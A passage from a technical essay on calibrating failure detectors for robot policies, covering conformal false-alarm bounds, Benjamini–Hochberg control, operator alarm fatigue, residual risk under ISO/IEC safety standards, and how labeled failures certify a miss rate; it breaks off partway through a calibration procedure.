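So far $f$ has been the false-alarm rate of a whole rollout. Applying the same limit to each check instead allows more false alarms per rollout, which lowers precision. VLA-TuG computes a score every 0.4 seconds in simulation, or 150 times in a one-minute rollout. If each check had a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and the checks were independent, the detector would flag 14% of successful rollouts. If 1% of rollouts failed and the detector caught 90% of those failures, its precision would be 6%.

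Splitting a 5% false-alarm rate evenly across the 150 checks would require at least 2,999 successful rollouts for calibration, compared with 19 for a single threshold on each rollout's highest score.

Even a false-alarm bound for the whole rollout covers only one rollout, and many jobs consist of several. *From Pixels to Shelf* (2025) tested a robot that stocks supermarket shelves, with about ten objects per task. It placed more than 98% of the objects correctly, but 9 of the 70 tasks (13%) were unsuccessful. If each object counts as a rollout with a 5% false-alarm rate, and false alarms are independent, a flawless ten-object task has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. For a 50-step procedure, the chance is 92%.

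Calibrating on whole tasks restores the 5% false alarm rate and raises the base rate of failure. At 90% detection, precision would be at most 27% per object but 73% per task. However, the threshold would be higher because it would lie near the highest score in ten objects instead of one, so detection would probably be lower. Eight of the nine unsuccessful tasks were only partial failures, and one required a person to step in. For an operator who cares only about failures that require a person to step in, the base rate is again low, at 1.4%.

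Collecting enough calibration data is easier for a robot that repeats a short task thousands of times. At 3,000 units per shift, an average of one false alarm per shift means a false-alarm rate of 1/3,000. Calibrating to that rate requires 2,999 successful runs, about one shift's output. A threshold that high may still miss failures.

### False-discovery-rate control for a fleet

A company with many robots could instead limit the share of false alarms among all alarms. The expected value of this share is the false discovery rate. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe it as wasted investigation effort divided by total investigation effort. The standard way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which dates from 1995. For a day with $m$ finished rollouts and a target rate $q$, it works as follows:

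1. Compute a conformal p-value for each rollout from the calibration successes.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Find the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $kq/m$.
4. Flag the $k$ rollouts with the smallest p-values, or none if there is no such $k$.

With 1,000 rollouts and a target of 10%, a single suspicious rollout needs a p-value of at most 0.0001 to be flagged. If ten rollouts are suspicious, a p-value of at most 0.001 is enough for each. Unlike a fixed threshold, the cut-off loosens as the number of suspicious rollouts grows.

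All the p-values share one calibration set, so they are not independent. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every new rollout tends to get a smaller p-value. Bates and colleagues proved that, under this particular dependence, the procedure still keeps the false discovery rate, averaged over calibration sets, at or below $q$ times the share of successes.

Successes alone cannot guarantee precision, and a bound on the false discovery rate does not change this, because it counts days without alarms as having a false share of zero. If the score is a random number, the procedure raises no alarm on about 90% of days. On the other 10%, at a 1% failure rate, about 99% of the runs it flags are successes. The false discovery rate is then about 10%, which meets the target, but an operator who receives an alarm should still expect it to be false. The procedure also gives no bound on misses,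 since a detector that never raises an alarm has a false discovery rate of zero.

The procedure also needs a large calibration set. With 99 successes, no p-value can be below 0.01. In the example with 1,000 rollouts, at least 100 would then have to score above the whole calibration set before the procedure flagged any. If only ten rollouts failed, it would almost certainly flag nothing, even if the score separated failures from successes perfectly. For ten failures to be enough, the calibration set needs at least 999 successes. At a base rate of 0.1%, the minimum is 9,999. With a large enough calibration set and a good score, the procedure can work very well. Hennhöfer and colleagues used 1,000 calibration points on Shuttle, a standard anomaly-detection dataset. They found 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of the alarms were false, against a target of 20%.

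The procedure needs all the day's p-values, and a rollout's highest score is final only when the rollout ends. A factory could therefore use it to choose which finished products to inspect, but not to stop an arm that is about to drop a part. Versions exist for decisions made one at a time, but Hennhöfer and colleagues note that these versions are more conservative in practice because they cannot use later p-values.

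The guarantee also holds only on average. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) points out that most existing methods control only the expected share of alarms that are false, so the share on a particular day can be higher. Bates and colleagues offer stricter p-values with a high-confidence guarantee. With 1,000 successes and 90% confidence, the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.001 to about 0.0046. In the example above, the builder would need about 4,600 successes instead of 999.

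A fleet manager might also want a single test of whether anything is wrong across all of today's rollouts. Fisher's method combines many p-values into one, but it assumes that they are independent. Bates and colleagues calculated that, with a large calibration set and three new rollouts for every calibration rollout, a test meant to give a false warning 5% of the time gives one 20.5% of the time. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is at least 72%.

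### How operators respond to false alarms

The main practical reason to bound false alarms is that people stop responding if there are too many. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) explained that this can happen even with a very sensitive detector and a strict threshold, because dangerous conditions are usually so rare that most warnings are false. Operators then often respond slowly or not at all.

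Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, measured this with 56 students in a simulated chemical plant. The students did mental arithmetic while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product. In all five groups, the system flagged 80% of the bad containers and 40% of the good ones. Only the share of bad containers differed between groups, which gave precisions from 10% to 90%. Each student knew the system's record from practice and from a table of its results.

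In the second half of the experiment, students whose alarms had 10% precision responded to about 16% of them, while students whose alarms had 70% or 90% precision responded to nearly all of them. Of the 35 students whose alarms had a precision of 50% or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, and another 16 responded to some and ignored others.

Earlier work also found this mixed behaviour. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students alarms of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true.

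If robot operators behaved this way, low precision would lead to missed failures. In the example with a 1% base rate, the detector catches 9 of 10 failures at a precision of 15%. An operator who responds to 15% of the alarms at random would act on one or two of those nine failures. The detector alone misses 10% of failures, but the detector and operator together would miss about 86%.

That figure is only a rough indication for a factory. In the plant simulation, a wrong response lost as many points as a correct one earned, so ignoring alarms was the best strategy when most were false. An operator who knows that a missed failure could break a robot has a reason to respond even to alarms that are probably false.

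The usual remedy for false alarms is to raise the threshold. Gupta, Kurtz and colleagues (2018), in *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection*, warn that this can suppress rare true alarms. They suggest first showing operators every alarm, then training a simple model on the ones the operators dismiss. This works only if operators check each alarm before dismissing it. Otherwise the model learns to suppress alarms for real failures too.

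Giving operators a way to check alarms seems more promising. Participants in a study by Manzey and colleagues ignored far fewer alarms when they could look up the underlying data before responding, although doing so took time from their other task. The benefit remained when checking took more work, but adding another task affected it. A robot operator can often check an alarm by looking at the camera image, so even a precision of 15% may be workable if the images are quick to judge and the operator has time.

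Staff may have little time to check each alarm. *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) describes remote staff who each watch twenty or more sidewalk robots and take over when one stalls. If one person watched twenty robot arms that each finished a task every half minute, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about two false alarms a minute.

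## When a missing bound on misses matters for safety

The same detector, with the same 5% bound on false alarms, could monitor a robot that folds towels or one that serves tea. A missed failure leaves a towel on the floor with the first robot, but may scald somebody with the second. The International Organization for Standardization's *Safety of machinery* (2015) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and residual risk as the risk that remains after protective measures.

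### Residual risk

If a failure detector is the robot's only protection, the residual risk per rollout is

$$\text{residual risk} = \pi\, m\, h,$$

where $\pi$ is the base rate, $m$ is the miss rate and $h$ is the average harm from a missed failure. The formula assumes that an alarm prevents the harm, so $m$ has to include failures that the detector flags too late for the robot to stop. The false-alarm rate does not appear in it.

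In a hypothetical example, two detectors each monitor 10,000 rollouts, of which 100 fail, and each missed failure ruins a part worth €200. Both detectors are certified to have a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

| | False alarms | Failures caught | Failures missed | Cost of missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | 495 | 90 | 10 | €2,000 |
| Second detector | 495 | 40 | 60 | €12,000 |
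| No detector | 0 | 0 | 100 | €20,000 |

The second detector leaves six times as much residual risk as the first, but both have the same certificate. A detector with that certificate could miss all 100 failures, so the lowest upper limit on residual risk that a builder can prove from successful runs alone is $\pi h$, the risk without any detector.

Alarm counts don't distinguish the two detectors either. The first raises 585 alarms and the second 535, but the number of false alarms varies by more than this difference of 50 from one calibration set to the next. With 629 successful calibration rollouts, the standard deviation of the true false-alarm rate is about 0.9 percentage points, or 85 alarms in 9,900 successful rollouts.

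Failures also differ in severity, and a single miss rate can hide this. For several kinds of failure, the formula becomes a sum:

$$\text{residual risk} = \sum_k \pi_k\, m_k\, h_k.$$

Suppose a robot fails 100 times, dropping a part in 95 cases and hitting a worker's arm in the other five. A detector that detects every drop but none of the blows has a miss rate of 5%, but it prevents none of the injuries.

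### What a threshold costs

Lowering the threshold catches more failures and raises more false alarms. Let $c_M$ be the extra cost of a failure when the detector misses it instead of catching it, and let $c_F$ be the cost of interrupting a rollout that would have succeeded. With a detection rate $r$ and a false-alarm rate $f$, both of which depend on the threshold $\delta$, the expected cost per rollout is

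$$C(\delta) = \pi\,\big(1-r(\delta)\big)\,c_M + (1-\pi)\,f(\delta)\,c_F.$$

If a lower threshold raises the detection rate by $\Delta r$ and the false-alarm rate by $\Delta f$, the first term shrinks by $\pi\,\Delta r\,c_M$ and the second grows by $(1-\pi)\,\Delta f\,c_F$. The change pays if

$$\pi\,\Delta r\,c_M > (1-\pi)\,\Delta f\,c_F,$$

that is, if the misses removed times their cost exceed the false alarms added times theirs.

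At the best threshold $\delta$, a very small change in the threshold changes the expected loss from misses and the expected loss from false alarms by equal and opposite amounts. If higher scores always mean a higher probability of failure, a rollout that scores exactly $\delta$ then fails with probability $c_F/(c_F+c_M)$, where $c_F$ is the loss from a false alarm and $c_M$ is the loss from a miss. When a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the robot should stop once the probability of failure reaches 1%.

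Success-only calibration controls only $f$ in this rule, because $r$ and $\pi$ both depend on failures. A builder who sets the false-alarm rate at 5% by convention is implicitly assuming how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, without knowing what ratio that is. In the earlier bell-curve example, where failures score two standard deviations higher than successes, 5% is the best choice if a miss is about 27 times as bad as a false alarm and 1% of rollouts fail. If 0.1% fail, it is the best choice only if a miss is about 275 times as bad.

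The same calculation works for measured rates. Römer and colleagues raised both FIPER's detection rate and its false-alarm rate by 19 percentage points when they replaced the band threshold with a separate threshold for each time step. In their simulated tests, where more than half of the rollouts failed, the switch reduces total harm if a miss is about as harmful as a false alarm. On a robot that fails 1% of the time, it reduces total harm only if a miss is more than 99 times as harmful as a false alarm.

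### A dropped towel and a spilled hot drink

Suppose a robot folds 10,000 towels and drops 100. Picking up and refolding a towel takes someone two minutes, and checking a false alarm takes half a minute, so a missed drop takes as much of their time as four false alarms. Suppose another robot carries hot tea to people at a table and also fails 100 times in 10,000 attempts, but its operator would accept 10,000 false alarms to prevent one missed spill.

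The table uses the bell-curve detector for both robots and measures the total cost in false alarms.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Missed failures | Total cost, towels | Total cost, hot drinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0 | 100 | 400 | 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 99 | 63 | 350 | 628,000 |
| 5% | 495 | 36 | 640 | 362,000 |
| 20% | 1,980 | 12 | 2,030 | 125,000 |
| 50% | 4,950 | 2 | 4,960 | 28,000 |
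| Every rollout flagged | 9,900 | 0 | 9,900 | 9,900 |

For the towels, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate wastes more time than it saves. The best threshold flags about 0.5% of successes and catches 27% of drops. Its total cost is about 336, only slightly better than having no detector.

For the hot drinks, this detector is too weak to protect the people at the table at any practical threshold. The best threshold flags about 90% of successes, and its total loss is equivalent to about 9,400 false alarms, hardly less than that of treating every attempt as a failure. How many false alarms a scald should count as is a judgement, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. Even if a missed spill counted as only 1,000 false alarms, the best threshold would flag 56% of successes.

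A better remedy is to make spills less harmful. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), the current edition, puts inherently safe design first among ways to reduce risk, followed by safeguards and then information for the user. A lid and cooler tea reduce the harm from every spill, including those the detector misses. If they made a missed spill only as bad as 50 false alarms, the best threshold would flag 9% of successes, and the total loss would fall from about 9,400 to about 2,200.

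A false alarm can cause harm as well as waste time. If the arm stops abruptly while pouring, the stop may cause the spill it was meant to prevent, and $c_F$ then has to include that risk.

### When a bound on false alarms is enough

A builder can check whether the missing bound matters by setting $m = 1$ in the residual risk formula, which assumes the detector misses every failure. If the resulting risk is acceptable, the robot would be safe enough without the detector. Adding the detector can then only help, as long as its alarms do no harm and nobody takes extra risks because of it.

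A missing bound on misses matters less for safety when the detector is only used to save time. Some builders use a detector to end hopeless attempts early so the robot can start again. A failure that it misses runs until the time limit, as it would have without the detector. The false-alarm rate is the right one to control here, because each false alarm ends an attempt that would have succeeded. The same applies to a detector that picks out recordings for people to review. However, if the builder retrains the policy on those recordings, failures with low scores will be missing from the training data, and the policy may keep making the same mistakes.

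Minor, reversible failures also pass the test. ISO defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, so a towel on the floor isn't harm unless someone slips on it and gets hurt. The factory can also count reversible failures afterwards. After a month of picking up towels, the staff know how many drops the detector missed and can adjust its threshold.

The bound can also be enough for a dangerous robot if another safeguard limits the harm. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* describes the requirements for robots that work beside people without a fence, including the limits on contact force and pressure in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots. If the robot cannot exceed these limits, a missed failure may still lead to a collision but should not injure anyone. But the safeguard has to work independently of the detector. If both rely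 on the same camera, a dirty lens could disable both.

### When it is not enough

A missing bound on misses matters most when a risk assessment relies on the detector for protection. This means assuming that the detector removes some share of the risk, and calibration on successful runs alone gives no evidence for that share.

The missing bound on misses matters more when failures cause irreversible harm, because operators cannot safely estimate the miss rate by counting the failures the detector missed. If a robot handles hot tea, each missed failure could scald someone.

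A detector with a valid 5% false-alarm certificate can make a robot more dangerous if people rely on it instead of watching the robot. Suppose an operator who watches continuously notices 70 of the 100 failures in time. The factory installs a detector, and the operator turns to other work until an alarm sounds. With the first detector in the table of 10,000 rollouts, missed failures fall from 30 to 10. With the second, they rise from 30 to 60.

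The absence of a flag can also be very weak evidence that a rollout will succeed. In that table, 0.6% of the rollouts that the second detector leaves unflagged fail, compared with 1% of all rollouts. If a detector flags 5% of successes and no failures, 1.05% of its unflagged rollouts fail, slightly more than the base rate.

### Why builders bound false alarms first

The main argument for bounding false alarms first is that people switch off a monitor that raises too many, and it then detects nothing. If operators act on a share $u$ of the alarms, regardless of which are real, the detection rate $r$ effectively falls to $u\,r$. In the bell-curve example, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% raises the detection rate from 64% to 88%. If this also causes operators to ignore more than 27% of the alarms, they stop fewer failures than before. In the chemical-plant experiment by Manzey and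 colleagues, students whose alarms were rarely real ignored far more than 27% of them.

The 2023 edition of ISO's machinery standard addresses this problem in a clause on "minimizing motivation to defeat safety functions". IBF Solutions reports that the new robot standard requires a separate function for normal stops, such as at the end of a shift, partly to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. The normal stop must also be safe, for instance by not releasing the load unintentionally.

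The argument shows that a safety monitor needs a low false-alarm rate, but not that a low rate is enough. A detector that never raises an alarm gives operators no reason to switch it off, but it misses every failure.

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, put the priorities the other way round. They studied warning systems for drivers and for a robot that grasps objects. They call a warning system $\epsilon$-safe if

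$$P(\text{warning} \mid \text{the situation is unsafe}) \ge 1-\epsilon,$$

and they aim for a small $\epsilon$, such as 2%, with as few unnecessary warnings as possible. Their reason is that an unnecessary warning "might only be an inconvenience", while a missing one can lead to catastrophe. They acknowledge that a system that always warns is $\epsilon$-safe for any $\epsilon$ and also useless.

A useless detector can satisfy either one-sided bound, but the bounds differ in which error increases when the score is poor. When Luo and colleagues bounded the miss rate, a worse score raised the false-alarm rate and left the miss rate unchanged. Success-only calibration keeps the false-alarm rate at 5%, so a worse score raises the miss rate instead. Operators notice extra false alarms, but extra misses may go unnoticed until something breaks, so extra false alarms are preferable in a monitor that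 protects people.

A detector can bound misses without causing constant interruptions. In many of the set-ups that Luo and colleagues tested, fewer than 1% of safe situations triggered a warning. But their method needs recordings of unsafe situations, which builders of success-only detectors set out to avoid needing. Römer and colleagues built FIPER without such recordings, but they still consider early warning especially important in surgery and shared assembly work, even if it brings more false alarms.

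### Diagnostic coverage in safety standards

Engineers dealt with undetected failures long before learned policies existed. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly, such as a light curtain that stops a press when a hand comes near. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical and electronic systems of this kind, and ISO 13849-1 applies to the control systems of machines. Both use diagnostic coverage to measure how well a system detects its own dangerous failures. The 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1 defines it as the rate of detected dangerous failures divided by the rate of all dangerous failures. The 2023 edition still lists it among the factors that determine how often a safety function fails dangerously.

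IEC 61508 describes the same quantity as the fractional decrease in the probability of dangerous hardware failures that results from automatic tests. A glossary entry, Schneider Electric's *DC*, gives the arithmetic. If dangerous failures occur at a rate $\lambda_D$ and the coverage is $DC$, the rate of undetected ones is

$$\lambda_{DU} = \lambda_D\,(1-DC).$$

This has the same form as $\pi\,m$ in the residual risk formula, with $DC$ in the place of the detection rate.

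| In the standards | For a robot failure detector | Known from successes alone |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of dangerous failures, $\lambda_D$ | Dangerous failures per hour of operation | No |
| Diagnostic coverage, $DC$ | Share of dangerous failures flagged in time | No |
| Undetected dangerous failures, $\lambda_{DU}$ | Dangerous failures missed per hour | No |
| Unnecessary stops | False alarms | Yes, an upper bound |

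A false-alarm bound guarantees no diagnostic coverage, because coverage is the share of dangerous failures that are detected, and a calibration set of successes contains no dangerous failures. The detector with the random-number score, for example, has a coverage of 5%. The bound does protect availability, the share of time in which the robot can work, but a note in ISO's definition of failure excludes failures that affect only availability from the standard's scope.

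A robot monitor's measured detection rate is not diagnostic coverage ($DC$) in the strict sense, so it can't simply replace $DC$ in a safety calculation, even if labeled failures support it. ISO uses "fault" to mean a random fault, such as a relay that wears out, and its definition of failure does not apply to items that consist only of software. When a policy puts the nut on the peg askew, no part is broken, and the error is closer to what the standard calls a systematic failure, which has a definite cause and disappears only after a change to the design or the way people use the machine.

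*Diagnostics on your Diagnostics*, an article by the chip maker Analog Devices, explains that the missing number, the detector's coverage, affects which safety integrity level a designer may claim under IEC 61508. For a part without a backup, the highest level allowed rises from none when the safe failure fraction, the share of all failures that are either harmless or detected, is below 60% to level 3 (out of four) when it reaches 99%. If half of a robot's failures were harmless, the first detector in the example would reach 95% and the second 70%, assuming both catch dangerous and harmless failures equally well. From successful runs alone, the builder could prove only the harmless 50%, which is too low for any claim.

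ISO 13849-1 instead grades safety functions by performance level, from a to e. Level d means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, according to the component maker IDEC. IBF Solutions reports that ISO 10218 now assigns a default level to almost every conceivable safety function of a robot installation, and that designers who want a different level must carry out a more comprehensive risk assessment. The default for the protective stop, which halts the robot when a protective device triggers it, is level d.

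Suppose a learned policy does something dangerous once in 1,000 hours, and only a failure detector can trigger the stop. Each miss is then a failure of the safety function. The first detector, with its 10% miss rate, would let through one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours, a hundred times the limit for level d. The second would let through six in the same time. To meet the limit, a detector would have to catch more than 99.9% of dangerous failures, even if the hardware never failed.

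IBF Solutions describes four safety functions: emergency stop, protective stop, reduced speed and a device that a person uses to permit motion. None of them requires judging whether the task is going well, so it is easier to add a learned detector to them than to replace one with it.

The rules for learned software are still changing. The vote on a third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, and the new scope includes a clarification on artificial intelligence (IEC, 2026). A draft from BSI, the British standards body, sorts such software into classes. The standard would apply directly to the first class, and to the second only with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

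Agia describes robots moving from assembly lines into homes, offices and shops, but ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part of ISO 10218, covers only workplaces that exclude the public and where the operators are working adults. It does not apply to service robots or household products, among other uses. A tea-serving robot in a factory's staff canteen might fall within its scope, but the same robot in a café would not, so its builder could not rely on the standard's default performance levels.

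## How labeled failures certify a miss rate

A builder who wants a guaranteed miss rate has to set or test the threshold on recorded failures, because training the score on them is not enough.

### Training on failures and calibrating on them

*SAFE* reports that when a VLA fails, even on different tasks, its internal activations tend to move into the same region, called the "failure zone". The paper trains two small networks to recognise this. The first scores every step between 0 and 1 and adds up the scores, and training pushes the total up in failed rollouts and down in successful ones. The second keeps a memory of earlier steps and gives a single score between 0 and 1. Averaged over four simulated set-ups, the first network reached an AUROC of 0.78 on tasks it had not trained on, compared with 0.74 for the best competing method.

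The threshold band still comes from successful rollouts only. According to the paper, when a score leaves the band, one can "declare a failure with nominal confidence" $1-\alpha$. That wording confuses a bound on false alarms with a bound on precision.

The researchers recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on a physical arm for each of 13 tasks. They treated ten tasks at a time as familiar, which gave them 300 failures on familiar tasks. Holding back 59 of those would have been enough to certify a miss rate of at most 5% on the same mix of tasks with 95% confidence.

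*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) instead builds its score from successful demonstrations, then uses labeled successes and failures to convert that score into a probability that the rollout will succeed. This conversion is also called calibration, but it aims to make the stated probabilities match the observed success rates, so that about 70% of rollouts given a 70% probability succeed. A constant guess can do well by that standard. In tests on the VLA π0.5, always predicting the average success rate gave a calibration error of 0.017, lower than VLAConf's 0.062, although it cannot tell failures from successes (AUROC 0.5, against 0.876 for VLAConf). Neither calibration error nor AUROC limits the share of failures that a given cut-off would miss.

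### The mirrored procedure

To bound misses, the builder applies the rank argument to failures instead of successes. In this section, $m$ is the number of recorded failures, not the miss rate, and $\varepsilon$ is the highest miss rate the builder will tolerate. The detector must be fixed beforehand and not trained on any of the $m$ failures.

1. Run the detector over each failed rollout and keep the highest score, $S_i$.
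2. Sort the $m$ highest scores from smallest to largest, $S_{(1)} \le \dots \le S_{(m)}$.
3. Compute $j = \lfloor (m+1)\varepsilon \rfloor$, where the brackets mean rounding down.
4. Use $S_{(j)}$, the $j$-th smallest score, as the threshold, and raise an alarm when a score reaches it.

With 99 failures and a 5% target, $j$ is 5. The threshold is the fifth-lowest score, and four of the recorded failures lie below it.

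Now let $S_{m+1}$ be the highest score of a new rollout that is going to fail. If it is exchangeable with the recorded failures, it has probability $1/(m+1)$ of taking each of the $m+1$ ranks. The detector misses it only if it scores below $S_{(j)}$, which means that its rank is $j$ or lower. There are $j$ such ranks, so

$$P(\text{miss}) \le \frac{j}{m+1} \le \varepsilon.$$

If $m$ is too small, $j$ is zero, and only a detector that flags every rollout meets the target. A 5% bound therefore requires at least 19 failures and a 1% bound at least 99, the same numbers as for false alarms. With 19 failures and a 5% bound, the threshold is the lowest failure score.

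This bound counts a failure as caught even if the detector flags it too late. For a bound on early detection, the builder marks when each recorded failure began and keeps the highest score up to that moment. This lowers the scores and therefore the threshold, so more successful runs trigger an alarm.

Labeling mistakes do less harm in a set of failures than in a set of successes. A success wrongly labeled as a failure usually has a low score, which lowers the threshold. The detector then raises more false alarms but does not miss more failures.

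### The miss rate of one threshold

This bound is marginal, and a builder with one set of failures wants to know about one threshold.

Suppose the threshold is the lowest of the $m$ scores. Its true miss rate exceeds $\varepsilon$ only if none of the $m$ recorded failures came from the lowest-scoring share $\varepsilon$ of all possible failures. If the failures are independent, the probability of that is

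$$P(\text{true miss rate} > \varepsilon) = (1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

If the alarm threshold is set at the lowest score among the labeled failures, the chance that the true miss rate exceeds a 5% target is 38% with 19 failures and just below 5% with 59. The table gives the smallest number of failures needed for several targets.

| Miss rate to certify | On average over calibration sets | With 90% confidence | With 95% confidence |
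|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 11 | 14 |
| 10% | 9 | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,302 | 2,995 |

Recording enough failures is the hard part. A robot that fails 1% of the time needs about 29,900 rollouts to produce 299 failures, which takes roughly 250 hours at half a minute per rollout. The robot in the functional-safety example did something dangerous once every 1,000 hours, and its protective stop needed a miss rate below 0.1%. Certifying that miss rate with 95% confidence would take about three million hours of operation.

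Lowering the miss rate also raises the false alarm rate. In the bell-curve example, where failures score two standard deviations above successes, a threshold that misses 5% of failures flags 36% of successes, and one that misses 1% flags 63%. If failures score three standard deviations above successes, these false alarm rates fall to 9% and 25%.

Recording more failures than the minimum reduces false alarms, because the builder can then set the threshold above some of them. At 95% confidence, a 5% bound on the miss rate allows a threshold at the second-lowest failure score with 93 failures, the third-lowest with 124 and the tenth-lowest with 311. In the two-standard-deviation example, a threshold at the lowest of 59 scores flags on average about 61% of successes, and one at the tenth-lowest of 311 flags about 45%. Even with unlimited failures, this share would not fall below 36% unless the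 builder accepted more misses or improved the score.

Labeled failures can also test an existing threshold, including one set from successful runs. A detector with miss rate $\varepsilon$ catches all $m$ independent failures with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, so catching all 59 of 59 failures rules out a miss rate above 5% with 95% confidence. Smaller tests give weaker bounds. In Agia's experiment with the chair-pushing robot, the two monitors together caught all ten failures, so their true miss rate could be as high as 26% at the same confidence level. STAC alone caught eight of the ten, so its true miss rate could be as high as 51%.

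### Luo and colleagues' warning system

Luo and colleagues built their method for situations where a model predicts what happens next. In their driving tests, Trajectron++ forecasts the paths of nearby cars. The score is the predicted distance to the nearest car, weighted so that cars along the direction of travel count as closer than cars to the side. A situation counts as unsafe if the same distance, computed from the cars' actual paths, falls below a fixed limit.

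A small distance means danger, so the scores run in the opposite direction from those of a failure detector. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of predicted distances from past situations that turned out unsafe, and let $g$ be the predicted distance in a new situation. The algorithm computes

$$q = \frac{\#\{a \in \mathcal{A} : a < g\} + U + 1}{|\mathcal{A}|+1}$$

and issues a warning if $q \le 1-\varepsilon$. The number $U$ is zero unless some distances are exactly equal to $g$, in which case the algorithm draws it at random to break the tie. The system therefore stays silent only if the new distance is larger than nearly all the distances that preceded trouble.

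Luo and colleagues prove that this rule misses an unsafe situation with probability at most $\varepsilon + 1/(|\mathcal{A}|+1)$. The extra term arises because their rule rounds the number of tolerated misses up. The procedure with $j$ rounds it down, which removes the term. To stay within a target miss rate, Luo and colleagues run the algorithm with an $\varepsilon$ small enough to offset the extra term. They advise collecting about 50% more unsafe examples than the minimum, or about 30 for a 5% target.

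They also prove a limit for anyone with too few failures. If a rule depends only on how the new score ranks among $m$ unsafe examples, and its miss rate is guaranteed to be at most $\varepsilon$ whatever the distribution, then

$$\text{false-alarm rate} \ge 1-(m+1)\,\varepsilon.$$

To see why, suppose there are nine labeled failures and the target miss rate is 5%. The most cautious rule that ever stays silent does so only when the new score looks safer than all nine, and it still misses 10% of failures. To reach 5%, the system has to warn regardless of the score half of the time, so it flags at least half of all safe situations. With four failures it flags at least 75%, and even a perfect score would not lower these figures. The proof covers only rules based on ranks, but Luo and colleagues conjecture that the limit holds for every rule.

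Their driving data came from two public collections, one with 952 scenes of 20 seconds from Boston and Singapore and the other with about 16,000 scenes of 25 seconds. Cars in the same scene affect each other, so the researchers drew one trajectory per scene to make the examples exchangeable. Calibration used only 50 to 70 unsafe cases from the first collection and about 50 from the second. Over 100 random splits, the average miss rate stayed within the bound and within one or two percentage points of the target. In the first collection, well under 1% of safe situations triggered a warning.

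The researchers then deleted safe examples so that unsafe ones made up a larger share of the calibration data. The results did not change noticeably, because the procedure uses only the unsafe examples. A builder can therefore collect failures at a much higher rate than they occur in use, as long as the collected failures are of the same kinds as those in use.

At a target of 4%, the miss rate in Luo and colleagues' results had a variance of 0.0019 between splits. That is a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, which is larger than the target, although they describe the variation as very low. Some of it comes from the limited number of unsafe test cases, and the rest from the spread between thresholds that a marginal guarantee allows. They argue that the variation matters little to an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but concede that this may be less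 reassuring to the owner of a large fleet.

The grasping test used simulated objects and a network that predicts from a depth image whether a proposed grasp will succeed. With a target miss rate of 5%, the system missed 5% of failed grasps and flagged 11% of successful ones. With a target of 10%, it missed 10% and flagged 4%. In the 2023 journal version, the researchers replaced the network's prediction with random noise. The miss rate stayed within the bound, but the system flagged 90% to 95% of successful grasps.

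### Does high confidence take far more failures?

Luo and colleagues present the marginal guarantee as needing far fewer unsafe examples than a high-confidence one. They write that the number needed grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$ for the marginal bound but to $1/\varepsilon^2$ for the high-confidence bound. If that were so, moving from a 5% to a 1% target would multiply the high-confidence requirement by 25.

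Their derivation uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an observed rate can stray from the true one. With $\delta$ as the accepted chance of error, it requires

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For 95% confidence, that is 600 failures for a 5% miss rate and almost 15,000 for 1%. The exact formula gives 59 and 299. Since $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$, it is enough to have

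$$m \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

which grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. At 95% confidence, the high-confidence bound costs about three times as many failures as the marginal one, at every target.

Hoeffding's inequality is so wasteful here because it uses the same margin of error whatever the true rate is. Observed rates vary most when the true rate is near 50%, and much less when it is near zero, where a safety monitor's miss rate should be. Luo and colleagues are right, however, that 30 failures are too few to certify a 5% miss rate at high confidence. Even if a fixed detector catches all 30, the builder can be only 79% confident that its miss rate is at most 5%.

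To avoid false alarms, a builder may want a threshold whose miss rate is only just below the target, but certifying that threshold takes many labeled failures. If a threshold misses 4% of failures, it takes about 1,300 labeled failures to have an even chance of certifying that its miss rate is at most 5%.

### Certifying both error rates at once

The threshold must be high enough to limit false alarms on successful runs and low enough to limit misses on failed runs, and there may be no threshold that does both. A builder could try many thresholds and pick the one that looks best on the calibration data, but its measured rates are too optimistic because its good results are partly luck.

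*Learn then Test* (2021) introduced a general method that corrects for this. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the method controls a risk, the average of any user-defined loss, without assuming anything about the data's distribution or the model's quality. For a failure detector, the two risks are the false-alarm rate and the miss rate.

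VLA-TuG, the detector in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, applies the method to early detection. Its network takes a VLA's internal activations as input and trains only on the part of each failed rollout before the failure began. The paper also tests the same network with whole-rollout labels like those of *SAFE* and with two other kinds of labels. On its LIBERO-X tasks, these alternatives reduced the paper's measure of early detection by 24% to 50% on average.

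The calibration then works as follows:

1. Fix a list of 181 candidate thresholds, from low to high.
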